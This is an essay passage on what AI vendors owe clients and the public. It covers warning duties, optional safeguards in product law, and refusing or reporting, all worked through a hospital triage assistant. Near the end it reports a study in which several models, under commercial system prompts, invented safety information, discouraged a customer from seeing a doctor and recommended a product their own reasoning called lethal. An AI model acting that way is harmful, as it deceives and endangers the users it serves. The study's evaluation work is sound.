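French law requires more of suppliers. It generally distinguishes a duty to inform the client of the relevant facts from a duty to advise it on its choice and a duty to alert it to risks. Since 2016, the French civil code has also required anyone negotiating a contract to share information that is decisive for the other party's consent, if that party is legitimately unaware of the information or trusts the person who has it. The parties can't exclude this duty by agreement. These two conditions correspond to two of the ethical grounds, superior knowledge and reliance.

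A French supplier also has to ask questions. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2014), held that a company installing telephone systems for clients with no technical knowledge had to find out what they needed and explain the technical constraints. The contract made the clients responsible for having adequate equipment, but the supplier still had to give them detailed information suited to their situation and prove that it had done so. A supplier that didn't ask how a client would use its product would therefore find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee the use.

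Clients get some latitude even when they could have checked the product themselves. In a decision that Mondaq (2002) describes as quite strict, a software buyer had received detailed documentation and seen a presentation, but had never pointed out the requirement that the product failed to meet. The court still expected the supplier to have been more active. A buyer who specializes in the supplier's field can expect less help, but a hospital specializes in medicine and would probably count as a layperson about language models under French law.

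In 2019, the appeal court in Lyon, France, held that a supplier had failed in its duty by accepting a specification several years old without criticising it or examining the client's existing system. According to a presentation from the Paris bar, Barreau de Paris (2023), the supplier should have warned the client and should not have committed itself to a project it knew to be unrealistic in time and resources. Under that reasoning, a vendor is at fault as soon as it signs a contract to launch in eight weeks if it knows that proper testing takes twelve.

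The duty continues after the contract is signed. CMS's *First case law on the apportionment of liability* confirms that the duty lasts throughout an agile contract, in which the supplier delivers software in stages and the client tests each one. Gide's *Unchanged password* gives an example from 2015. A company had left the default password on its telephone system for about three years, and hackers used the system to make international calls. Changing the password was the company's job, but a commercial court held its maintenance provider liable for not warning it of the risk.

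French courts also have a more flexible answer to the objection that the client would have ignored the warning, because they can compensate the loss of a chance. Suppose poor advice costs a hospital $1 million, and there was a 40% chance that it would have heeded a proper warning. An English judge would award nothing for that loss, because the hospital would probably have ignored the warning, but a French judge could award $400,000. The law firm Derriennic (2025) describes two cases in which appeal courts accepted that a professional had failed to inform or advise, but refused any damages because the claimant had not expressly asked for compensation for a lost chance. The Cour de cassation ruled in June 2025 that judges may not refuse compensation on that ground.

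These duties come from general contract law, and the EU AI Act adds information duties of its own for some systems.

### Failure to warn in American product law

In the United States, a product can be legally defective because its maker left out a warning, even if the product is otherwise well made. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls a product defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts disagree about when software counts as a product, so the rules below apply to AI systems partly by analogy.

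The *Restatement* also covers warnings after a sale. A seller owes one if a reasonable person in its position would give it, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the danger.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on what it says.
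- The risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A vendor with a live connection to one hospital can meet the middle two far more easily than Nu-Way, which had thousands of boosters in other people's boiler rooms.

Many American states also presume that the user would have heeded a proper warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. The BHS building's owner might have done better in one of those states on the same facts.

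#### The learned intermediary

A drug company usually meets its duty by warning the prescribing doctor instead of every patient who takes the drug. The doctor, called the "learned intermediary", understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether the risk is worth taking.

That reasoning depends on a doctor making the decision. In two polio vaccine cases, in 1968 and 1974, federal appeal courts refused to apply the defence because no one had weighed the individual risk to the people who received the vaccine. The vaccine's makers had to make sure that a warning reached the people being vaccinated.

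The hospital's assistant would somewhat resemble a prescription drug if the nurse check were in place, since a trained person would stand between the product and the patient. The vendor might hope that warning the hospital is enough, but by refusing to pay for the nurse, the hospital has removed the person whose judgement would justify leaving the patients uninformed.

#### The sophisticated user

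American law recognises the "client is the expert" objection as a defence. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued a manufacturer for not warning him that refrigerant forms a poisonous gas when heated. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him, because technicians with his training could be expected to know about the danger.

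The same court was stricter in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), where the buyer was the expert and someone else was hurt. Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, an experienced manufacturer of asbestos products, and a man who later handled Johns-Manville's pipes became ill. A supplier in that position must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos did not excuse Special Electric.

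The hospital case is closer to *Webb*, because the patients bear the harm. Even if the vendor tells the hospital about the misread messages, the vendor still needs reason to think the hospital will protect its patients. An email from the hospital refusing to pay for a nurse is evidence that it won't.

#### Parts made by someone else

When a danger arises only from combining several companies' parts, it isn't obvious which company should warn about it. The US Supreme Court considered this in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The defendants had made pumps, turbines and blowers for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, but the makers often delivered it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans exposed to the asbestos developed cancer.

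The manufacturers argued that they owed no warning about something they hadn't supplied. The veterans' families wanted a duty whenever a manufacturer could foresee that someone would add a dangerous part. By six votes to three, the Court chose a rule in between. A manufacturer must warn when:

1. its product requires the incorporation of a part;
2. it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
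3. it has no reason to believe that the product's users will realise that danger.

The majority thought a test based on foreseeability alone would reach too many companies and lead to too many warnings, since almost any product can foreseeably end up next to a dangerous one. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, preferred the traditional rule that each company is responsible for its own product, which it knows best. The decision binds only courts applying maritime law, and state courts can adopt a different rule.

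The test applies to the maker of the main product, so in AI it fits the application vendor best. The hospital's assistant can't work without a model. If the vendor has reason to know that the model misreads short, colloquial messages, it isn't excused from warning just because another company trained the model. The model developer is a component maker and comes under separate rules. Under the *Restatement*, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if it substantially participates in integrating the component and the integration makes the main product defective.

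The hospital web form that cuts messages off after 160 characters is a harder case. The assistant needs some way to receive messages, but it doesn't need that form. If the hospital picked the form from several that would have worked, the first condition isn't met, even if the problem was foreseeable. It would be met if the vendor had told the hospital to use that form, because the Court treated directing a customer to add a part like requiring it. The test in English law is probably simpler. If the vendor noticed the truncated messages after launch, *Murphy* suggests that it should have told the hospital.

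### What the professional codes ask

Professional codes apply to engineers as individuals, whatever their employer's contract says, but many people who build AI systems do not belong to any of the bodies that issue these codes.

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) deals most directly with what happens when an expert is overruled. If overruling engineers endangers life or property, they must "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". They must also tell clients when they believe a project won't succeed. Members of the IEEE, the largest association of electrical and electronics engineers, promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", but its code doesn't cover what to do if the client dismisses the warning.

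The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires its members to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and its code covers what they may have to do if leaders don't act. The code also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". A separate code for software engineers, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, gives more practical steps. An engineer who thinks a project is likely to fail should document the problem, collect evidence and report promptly to the client or employer.

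Because of the phrase "client or employer", the engineer who measured 12 errors in 1,000 can satisfy most of this language by telling only her manager. If the manager softens the result before it reaches the hospital, she may have followed her code even though the hospital doesn't know the error rate she measured. The vendor needs to make sure the hospital receives her result unchanged.

### Two warnings for the hospital

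Suppose the vendor finishes its tests three weeks before the planned launch. It might send this to the hospital's project manager:

> Like any AI system, the assistant may occasionally misclassify messages. We recommend appropriate human oversight and encourage you to consider clinical risk when planning your launch.

Or it might send this to the chief executive and the chief medical officer, with a copy to the project manager:

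> We advise you not to launch the assistant on 1 June without a nurse check. In our tests it wrongly told 12 of 1,000 urgent patients to wait. You receive 2,000 urgent messages a month, so we expect about 24 such errors a month. Your staff now answer about 15 urgent messages a month too late. Chance alone means the assistant's true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 42, so we can't be certain it is worse than your staff. We have not yet tested it on your own patients' messages, and its results on those could be better or worse. If a nurse checks every message that might be urgent, we expect about 4 errors a month. Setting this up takes four weeks and needs nursing time. Please tell us in writing by Friday whether you want to (a) wait and launch with the nurse check, (b) keep your present arrangements, or (c) launch on 1 June without the check. If you choose (c), please name the person who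 made the decision. We would like to speak to you both before Friday.

The short warning would not discharge the duty, although everything in it is true and it recommends human oversight. It would be equally true of an assistant that made one error a year. A reader can't tell from it that anyone has measured anything, that the errors involve urgent patients, or that a decision is needed before the launch. Nu-Way's notices failed for much the same reason, even though they described a particular machine.

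The longer warning would discharge the duty to inform, as long as it reaches people who can still delay the launch. It may contain more than a court would demand. Simon's two sentences about gas boosters had no numbers, and an English judge might accept a plain statement that the assistant sometimes tells urgent patients to wait and shouldn't run without a nurse. But the hospital has to compare the assistant with its own staff, which it can't do without the error rate. The vendor already has the figure, so including it takes no extra work.

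The statement about uncertainty belongs there too. A vendor might be tempted to leave it out because it gives an impatient executive something to argue with. If the vendor left it out and the hospital's own analyst then found that the range overlaps with the staff's record, the hospital would have reason to doubt the rest of the letter.

Too many warnings can hide the important one. Suppose the vendor's documentation lists 60 known limitations, from slow loading to odd formatting, and missed emergencies are number 43. The vendor has technically disclosed the danger, but few people will read that far. Cutting the list to one item would also be risky, because a minor limitation may matter to a client with unusual needs. The vendor can keep the full list for reference and send a separate warning about the serious danger to different people, with a question they have to answer.

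If the hospital doesn't reply, it hasn't made a decision, and *Plant* suggests that the vendor should press harder. The vendor can phone the medical director, ask for the matter to go to the board, and say plainly that it has had no answer. If the hospital chooses (c), the vendor has told it what it needed to know. But the warning doesn't make the patients any safer, and whether the vendor may then switch the assistant on is a separate question.

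The letter also goes out of date. If the hospital launches with the nurse check and its records show 12 missed messages a month instead of 4, the vendor owes the hospital a new warning with the new number. The vendor also owes a new warning if the model developer replaces the model and the vendor's test results get worse, because the hospital agreed to the launch based on figures that are no longer accurate.

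## Safeguards the client does not want

Suppose the hospital's executives understand the vendor's warning letter but still choose to launch on 1 June without the nurse check. The vendor can supply the assistant as ordered, or it can change the software so that the assistant never answers a possibly urgent message until a clinician has seen it. That change would be a fixed safeguard, which the client can't remove, rather than an adjustable one, which the client can decline or switch off.

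Makers of buses, loaders and presses have faced the same choice for decades, because they often sell safety devices as optional extras. When a buyer declines one and someone gets hurt, American courts have to decide whether the maker should have left the decision to the buyer.

### The bus company that declined the alarms

The usual starting point is the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). Huntington Coach, a school bus company, bought ten new buses in 1988. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed, but Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, turned it down. He said the alarm "screams", and the company's yard was in a residential area where neighbours already complained about noise. He told his drivers to take care and sound the ordinary horn instead. That September, a colleague reversing a bus in the yard hit Concetta Scarangella,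 a driver, and severely injured her.

She argued that every bus has a large blind spot behind it, so the alarm should have been standard. The court rejected her claim and set out three conditions under which a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety feature:

- **Knowledge:** the buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
- **Safe use:** there are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
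- **Judgement:** the buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of doing without the feature in its own intended use.

A buyer that meets all three conditions is better placed than the manufacturer to decide. Clifford had worked for the company for over 30 years and ran 190 buses. The buses reversed only in the yard, where there were no schoolchildren and the drivers could keep clear by being careful. The feature also had a drawback there. Wilson Elser's *Optional Safety Features Let the Sophisticated Purchaser Decide* (2014) points out that a device that helps in one setting may increase the risk of injury in another.

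Ten years later, the same court was less favourable to the sellers in *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (Pigott, 2009), where a warehouse worker fell when a truck pulled away from a loading ramp. His employer knew about a device that locks trucks to the dock and had declined it, but the sellers couldn't show that the ramp had a reasonably safe normal use without it. The manufacturer had warned in its own brochure that trucks could creep forward "even with the brakes set and the wheels chocked". Judge Smith, dissenting, thought it should be enough that some buyers could safely do without the lock. Even the cheapest model would have added more than 50% to the price of the ramp.

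The brochure is an awkward precedent for the hospital's vendor. In its letter, the vendor warns that about 24 urgent patients a month will get the wrong answer, and a patient's lawyer could quote that as proof that the unchecked assistant is dangerous in normal use. Saying nothing wouldn't help either, because the hospital would then lack the knowledge that the New York test requires.

Other states have different rules. ALFA International's *When No Good Deed Goes Unpunished*, a survey for defence lawyers, describes a 1972 New Jersey case about a punch press. The manufacturer offered a two-button switch that kept the operator's hands away from the press, but only as an option. The state's highest court held that decisions about fitting safety devices "should not be left to purchasers" unless the device would make the machine unusable. In 2016, by contrast, a federal appeals court applying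 Iowa law sided with a mower manufacturer that had sold rollover protection as an extra.

### When the buyer is not the user

Huntington controlled the yard and employed the people in it. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, Chief Judge DiFiore considered a buyer with much less control, a company that rented out small loaders with open cabs. Elias Fasolas rented one and was using it on his family's land when a small tree slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him. Bobcat, the manufacturer, sold a door kit for $800 to $1,000, and the loader itself cost about $22,000. The rental company had bought its loaders without the kit.

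A jury awarded Fasolas's estate $1 million and put half the fault on the rental company and half on the two Bobcat businesses. A lower appeal court held that the *Scarangella* exception could never protect a manufacturer that sells to a rental company. In 2019 New York's highest court disagreed and ordered a new trial, without deciding whether Bobcat met the three conditions.

DiFiore reasoned that a rental company may know its customers well and can refuse to rent a machine for an unsuitable job. Control over how people use the product is relevant but not decisive. The rental company also had a financial reason to care about safety, because injured customers could sue it. The bus company had less reason to, because workers' compensation shielded it from its employees' claims. Requiring every rented machine to carry every available device could also make renting too expensive for occasional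 users.

Judge Rivera, the only dissenter, thought the buyer's knowledge should excuse the manufacturer only if the buyer uses the product or controls the place where people use it, and a rental company does neither. She doubted that a weekend gardener could weigh the risks of construction machinery after a five-minute explanation. She also doubted that this rental company had made a real choice. Testimony from two of its employees suggested that they learned about the door only after the accident, and the 20-item checklist that Bobcat's distributor went through at delivery didn't mention the door by name.

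Even if the majority was right to avoid a blanket rule, Rivera seems right that a buyer can only make the decision well if it can do something about the danger or pass the information to someone who can. She suggested that a manufacturer's contract could require the rental company to tell each customer what the optional equipment is for.

### Does the hospital meet the three conditions?

These cases apply to AI only by analogy, partly because a nurse is not a part that a manufacturer can add to a product. The closest equivalent to the optional alarm is the software hold, which prevents automatic replies to messages that may be urgent. The hospital is declining both the hold and the nurse that the hold would require.

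The vendor's letter provides much of the evidence that the hospital meets the knowledge condition. New York courts insist that the buyer was actually aware the safety feature was available. In a 2021 case about a truck without a reversing alarm, the buyer testified that he "didn't know" the alarm was an option, and that was enough to put the condition in doubt. The hospital can't say this, because the vendor offered it the nurse check in writing. It is less certain that the hospital knows the product "thoroughly." Clifford had spent decades around buses, but the hospital has never used this system and has read only one letter about it.

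The vendor would have the most trouble showing that the assistant is safe to use without a nurse. It is probably safe enough for questions about appointments or parking. But unlike Huntington, which could keep its reversing buses in the yard, the hospital can't keep messages about chest pain out of the inbox. One message in 20 is urgent, and the assistant has to identify which. On Judge Smith's reading, the vendor could point to another client that uses the assistant only for billing questions and safely does without the nurse. But the majority in *Passante* looked at how people normally used the ramp, and the vendor would probably lose under that approach.

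The hospital knows enough about its staff, budget and patients to exercise judgement. It can also be sued, which DiFiore counted in the rental company's favour. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive here, because a patient whom the assistant told to wait may never connect that advice with any harm that followed.

Refusing the nurse check leads to about 20 more missed urgent messages a month. Whether that makes the design unreasonable depends partly on what the check costs. Ausness explains in *Danger Is My Business* that American product law mostly requires optimal safety, not the maximum that technology allows. A manufacturer should keep adding protection as long as each addition costs less than the accidents it prevents.

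At $20,000 a month, the nurse costs $1,000 for each missed message prevented, though the vendor's test leaves that figure quite uncertain. If the nurse always prevents five-sixths of the misses, as the vendor estimates, the cost per miss prevented is $2,000 if the assistant alone would miss 12 messages a month, and about $570 if it would miss 42. A missed heart attack or stroke does far more than $2,000 of harm, so the nurse check is well worth its cost unless nearly all the missed messages turn out to be trivial.

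### The alert that airlines did not know they had lost

Unlike the buyer in *Scarangella*, the airlines that bought Boeing's 737 MAX didn't know exactly what they were refusing. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, and a cockpit alert to warn pilots when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant this alert to be standard. A separate dial showing the measured angle was optional, and fewer than one in five of the planes delivered before the first crash had it.

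The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a supplier's July 2015 fix for a different fault in the display software had made the alert work only on planes with the optional dial. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this effect. It discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the plane, and decided to leave the repair until 2020.

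One employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert. By the time a Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes on which the alert didn't work.

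Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* says that the company didn't deactivate the alert intentionally and has never considered it a safety feature. The US aviation regulator agreed that the alert wasn't critical to safety, but said that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every plane. In both MAX crashes, bad data from a sensor led an automatic system to keep pushing the nose down. Indonesian investigators found that the missing alert had made the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. Nobody can say that a working alert would have saved them, and the automatic system's reliance on one sensor at a time was a more direct cause.

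The airlines that declined the dial did not know they were also giving up the alert. Boeing therefore had no client decision about the alert to defer to, and it would be wrong to describe this as Boeing charging extra for a safety feature.

AI products can easily develop the same fault. Suppose the hospital's vendor builds an alarm for urgent messages that nobody has opened for an hour, and the alarm runs on the software behind an optional reporting dashboard. A hospital that declines the dashboard to save money would also lose the alarm. To catch this, the vendor has to test the product with each option switched off and tell clients what stops working.

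### Should the client decide?

The argument for leaving safeguards to the client goes beyond product law. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The client knows its own setting better than the provider does.
2. It knows the risk and consents to it.
3. It bears the cost if it is wrong.
4. Whoever knows the setting, consents to the risk and bears the cost should make the decision.

The argument for letting a client decline a safeguard is good when the client alone would bear the loss. A retailer that buys a stock-ordering system and declines a limit on order sizes may end up with more stock than it can sell. Because that loss falls on the retailer, a provider that insists on the limit is interfering in the retailer's business.

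#### Knowledge of the setting

Clients often know things that make a safeguard unnecessary. For example, a hospital might use an assistant only to draft replies that a nurse already reads before sending, so a second nurse check would add nothing.

The vendor can therefore usefully ask the client for a reason that depends on the setting. Clifford's reason was that the alarm would have disturbed the neighbours, and he substituted the horn. The first hospital's reason is that it doesn't want to pay, which would apply equally in any setting, and it has proposed no substitute. Having a substitute doesn't prove safety, though. Scarangella testified that she heard no horn, and DiFiore noted that there was no evidence the driver had sounded it.

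#### Consent

The hospital can consent to risks to itself, but not on behalf of the patient with chest pain. ALFA International warns that judges may be less willing to accept a company's choice when the victim is an employee who had no part in it. Patients are in an even weaker position because they can't see that the assistant has misread a message, whereas the drivers in the bus yard could see a bus and step aside.

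One objection is that hospitals make decisions like this all the time. They decide how many nurses work at night and which scanner to buy, and some patients die who would have lived under a different budget. Hospitals don't ask each patient to approve the rota, and they couldn't operate if every affected person had to consent.

So actual consent can't be the test. A better test is whether the patients would have reason to agree beforehand, when none of them knows whose message will go wrong. With the nurse check, the chance of an urgent message going wrong falls from the present 0.75% to 0.2%, and routine messages get faster replies. Almost anyone would accept that, even though about four patients a month will still get a bad answer. Without the nurse check, the chance rises from 0.75% to 1.2%.

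Some patients might accept the extra danger in exchange for quick answers to everything else, but they would be much less likely to if they knew that avoiding it costs 50 cents a message. That is the cost of the nurse averaged over 40,000 messages, and it removes a 1-in-2,000 chance that a message describes an emergency and the assistant tells the patient to wait it out.

The hospital could come closer to real consent by telling patients that software writes the replies and giving them a button that sends the message to a nurse instead. That would help people who suspect that something is seriously wrong, but not someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and has good reason to trust a reply from the hospital.

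#### Bearing the cost

The hospital saves the nurse's salary, while patients suffer most of the harm. Promising to pay claims doesn't give the hospital the same stake as a patient, because it may never receive most of the claims and money can't repair a patient's damaged heart.

The argument for client choice therefore fails at its two most important steps in the hospital case. The hospital's knowledge of its setting is a reason for the vendor to listen, and perhaps to redesign the safeguard, but it doesn't give the hospital the right to accept the risk for its patients.

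### Objections to fixed safeguards

#### Paternalism

Clients resent a supplier that thinks it knows better, and may call it paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, so the charge would be fair in the retailer's case but not in the hospital's, where the vendor would be overriding the client for the good of patients.

A more serious version of the complaint is that the vendor lacks the authority to insist. Unlike the vendor, the hospital employs doctors, answers to regulators and has to balance this risk against every other use of $20,000. It might otherwise spend the money on a ward where it would save more people, in which case the vendor's insistence does harm. The vendor should change its mind if the hospital shows it such a plan, but not if the hospital says only that money is tight.

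#### Over-blocking

A safeguard that stops too much can be worse than none. If the assistant flagged messages at the same rate as the screen that Basu and colleagues tested, it would flag about 29,000 of the hospital's messages a month. At a minute each, reading them would take about 490 hours, the work of roughly three full-time nurses. A single nurse with that queue would soon approve replies without reading them, and the hospital would no longer have a real check. If the assistant flagged 4,000 messages, reading them would take 67 hours.

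The loader's door had a similar problem. Bobcat didn't recommend it for moving soil because it blocked the driver's view and made it harder to escape from the cab. Fitting the door to every machine might have prevented one kind of accident and caused another.

The vendor's hold could also leave the hospital with more failures than it has today. Suppose that the 4 errors remaining with the nurse check are all urgent messages that the assistant never flags. The vendor can't supply clinicians, so if it builds in the hold and the hospital still hires nobody, the present staff will have to handle the flagged messages. If they are as slow as they are now, they will answer about 15 too late. That makes 19 failures a month, which is fewer than the 24 expected without the hold but more than the 15 the hospital has today. The hold improves on the present only if staff who no longer read routine messages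 can cut their late answers below 11.

#### Lost usefulness

Fixed safeguards can also make a product worse at legitimate work. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test when it would otherwise have scored 90%.

The ten-point drop is partly intended, since the test measures the skill that the developer wanted to limit. But the safeguard also limits that skill for companies that hire people to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. It may also leave most of the danger in place, because criminals could still do a great deal of damage with a model that scores 80%.

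When a developer publishes a model's weights, leaving material out of the training data may be the closest it can get to a permanent safeguard. Anyone with enough data and computing power can train that material back in, but a filter placed around the model is even easier to remove, because whoever runs the weights can leave it out.

These objections are mostly reasons to design safeguards well and to allow exceptions. A provider should make a safeguard mandatory when serious harm would fall on people who haven't agreed to the risk and can't protect themselves, and when the safeguard works without imposing an unreasonable burden. If a client can show that its setting is different, the provider can grant it an exception. When a safeguard doesn't meet the conditions for being mandatory, a clear warning is enough, and the client can choose.

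### What AI clients can switch off

The large AI companies already sort protections in roughly this way. Microsoft, for example, applies content filters to the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. According to its 2025 documentation, the filters rated text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at severity levels from safe to high, and by default blocked anything rated medium or high. Any client could make them stricter, or loosen them to block only the high level, but needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off.

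Such approval lets a provider hear a client's reasons before removing a protection. For example, a charity that helps victims of violence may need to handle descriptions that a general filter would block. But these filters would not protect the hospital's patients. A reply such as "This can wait until Monday" contains no violence or hate, and is dangerous only because of the message it answers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, sorts instructions by who may override them. In the versions from late 2025, neither businesses building on a model nor their users could override the top-level rules, which OpenAI called root rules. A business could change many of the others, including defaults about style and subject matter, and could decide how much freedom to give its users.

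Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, also lets a business restrict or widen what Claude does by default, within Anthropic's limits, but it keeps some protections for users whatever the business wants. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that the company may give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

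If the hospital's assistant ran on Claude, the hospital therefore couldn't properly instruct it to stop sending people to the emergency department. But Claude can refer a patient to emergency services only if it recognises the emergency, and in the 12 errors in 1,000 the assistant didn't. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

Anthropic's usage policy comes closest to mandating the nurse check, because it requires a qualified person to review triage advice. A vendor building on Claude could tell the hospital that the check isn't negotiable and point to Anthropic's policy as the reason. But this safeguard exists only in a contract, so the software will run just as well if the hospital agrees to the review and then assigns nobody to do it.

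Providers can fix a safeguard in place by training it into the model, building it into the software around the model, or writing it into the terms. Training is hard for an ordinary client to undo, but it works only most of the time. A software hold works every time the assistant flags a message, but somebody still has to answer. Contract terms can cover almost anything, but the provider may not find out when a client ignores them, and a powerful client may press the provider to drop one, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A vendor that takes the nurse check seriously would use the terms to require a clinician and the software to make the assistant wait for one.

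### Do models keep their limits under sales pressure?

If a client can persuade a model to ignore a safeguard, it doesn't have to switch the safeguard off. Businesses usually give a model written instructions, called a system prompt, which it receives before the user's first message. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, March 2026) tested whether commercial instructions in the system prompt would lead models to put sales ahead of users' safety.

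The 32 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the model acted as a sales assistant with a list of products, and the products that earned the business more could do the customer more harm. Each scenario had five versions, from one with no commercial goal to one in which the model was told that only revenue mattered and that it should leave out caveats that might deter a buyer.

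Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1, where the model protected the customer, to 10, where it fully complied with the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. They give these rates for the most extreme instructions:

| Model | Failures in healthcare | Failures overall |
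|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

In one conversation, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic customer that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe. In another conversation, it identified a cleaning product as potentially lethal in its written reasoning, then recommended it anyway. Petrova and Burden found 124 cases of invented safety information, but only five in which a model reasoned that it should refuse and then complied.

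The title refers to the further finding that none of the eight models resisted significantly more as the possible harm grew. Five did significantly worse in the more dangerous scenarios. The correlation between danger and failure was moderate for Mistral Large, at 0.48 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and weak for DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.17. The finding means little for Claude Opus 4.5, which never failed and so could not improve as the danger grew. Subject matter may also explain some of the pattern in the other models, since healthcare had the highest failure rates for most of them and probably supplied many of the most dangerous scenarios.

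The judge was also the only model with a perfect record, which suggests it may have favoured itself. Petrova and Burden compared the scores it gave with those from other judges and from people. They found almost no sign of favouritism, and the human scores agreed closely with the judge's (a correlation of 0.84). These results support the ranking more than the exact percentages.

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the average score. Petrova and Burden report that extreme pressure raised the average by 504% from a baseline of 1.08, which would put it at about 6.5. But in the table, most conversations score below 7 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaves safely throughout. The failure rates may include conversations with milder instructions. If so, the models failed more often under extreme pressure than the table suggests.

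Some failures occurred even without the commercial language. In the version with no sales goal, where the instructions told the model to put customers' safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and hide it from their parents. Such failures were rare in that version, as the low baseline score shows, but commercial pressure can't have caused them.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released more capable ones, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular product in December 2026. The rates of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for GPT-5.2 show that models could already resist commercial instructions, at least in simulated conversations in English. Because the models differed widely, a vendor has reason to test for this resistance before choosing one.

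Few hospitals would tell an assistant that only revenue matters, but one might add "reassure patients and avoid unnecessary visits" to its instructions a week after launch, to reduce crowding in the emergency department. The vendor measured its rate of 12 errors in 1,000 with the old instructions, so nobody would know whether it still held. The vendor can guard against this by making the instructions about urgent messages read-only and rerunning its tests whenever the hospital changes the rest.

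## Refusing, withdrawing and reporting outside the contract

Suppose the hospital rejects the nurse check and orders the vendor to remove the hold on urgent messages. The vendor can refuse to supply the assistant or the part of it that causes the danger. If the assistant is already running, the vendor can suspend it. The vendor can also report the danger to someone outside the contract, such as a health regulator.

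### What justifies each step

Declining the work is the easiest of the three to justify before a contract exists, because the hospital has no claim on the vendor's work and would still have its existing staff. The vendor doesn't need proof that the unchecked assistant is worse than those staff. It can also decline in part, for example by offering a version that handles billing questions for patients who choose "billing" from a menu. Once the vendor has signed, refusing to deliver may breach the contract, so a careful vendor negotiates a right to hold back the launch if the tests go badly.

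Suspending a live service can hurt the people the suspension is meant to protect. Suppose the hospital launched without the check and moved its message staff to other work. If the vendor switches the assistant off overnight, about 1,300 messages a day arrive with hardly anyone to read them. If the hospital needs two weeks to bring its staff back, and 5% of urgent messages are answered late in the meantime, there are 50 failures. The unchecked assistant would have made about 12 in the same two weeks. Once the staff return, they make nine fewer failures a month than the assistant would have, so it takes more than four months to offset the extra failures from the sudden switch-off. A month's notice would avoid most of that harm.

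The answer changes if the assistant gets much worse. If a new model raised the assistant's miss rate to 10%, the assistant would miss about 100 urgent messages in those two weeks, and the vendor should switch it off at once.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may similarly withdraw when a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, but must give the client reasonable notice and time to find another lawyer.

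Reporting to an outsider breaks a confidence. Clients tell vendors about their staffing, patients and past mistakes, and they would say less if every disagreement might reach a regulator. But the hospital can't waive its patients' safety through a promise of secrecy. The lawyers' rules again set a sensible threshold by permitting a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

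The philosopher Richard De George proposed a stricter test for engineers in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash. He thought an engineer may go public if the product will do serious harm and the engineer has told a superior and exhausted the internal channels. Going public becomes a duty only if the engineer also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think going public will work.

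The vendor's evidence might not convince an impartial observer, who would see that the assistant's error rate could be lower than the staff's. However, De George was writing about going public, and a confidential report to a regulator does less damage if it turns out to be mistaken. A regulator can also demand the hospital's records and learn what the vendor can't. A report to a regulator therefore needs weaker evidence than a call to a newspaper, and the vendor can leave out patients' names and anything else irrelevant to the danger.

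### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented refusal by an AI company is Anthropic's, in its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

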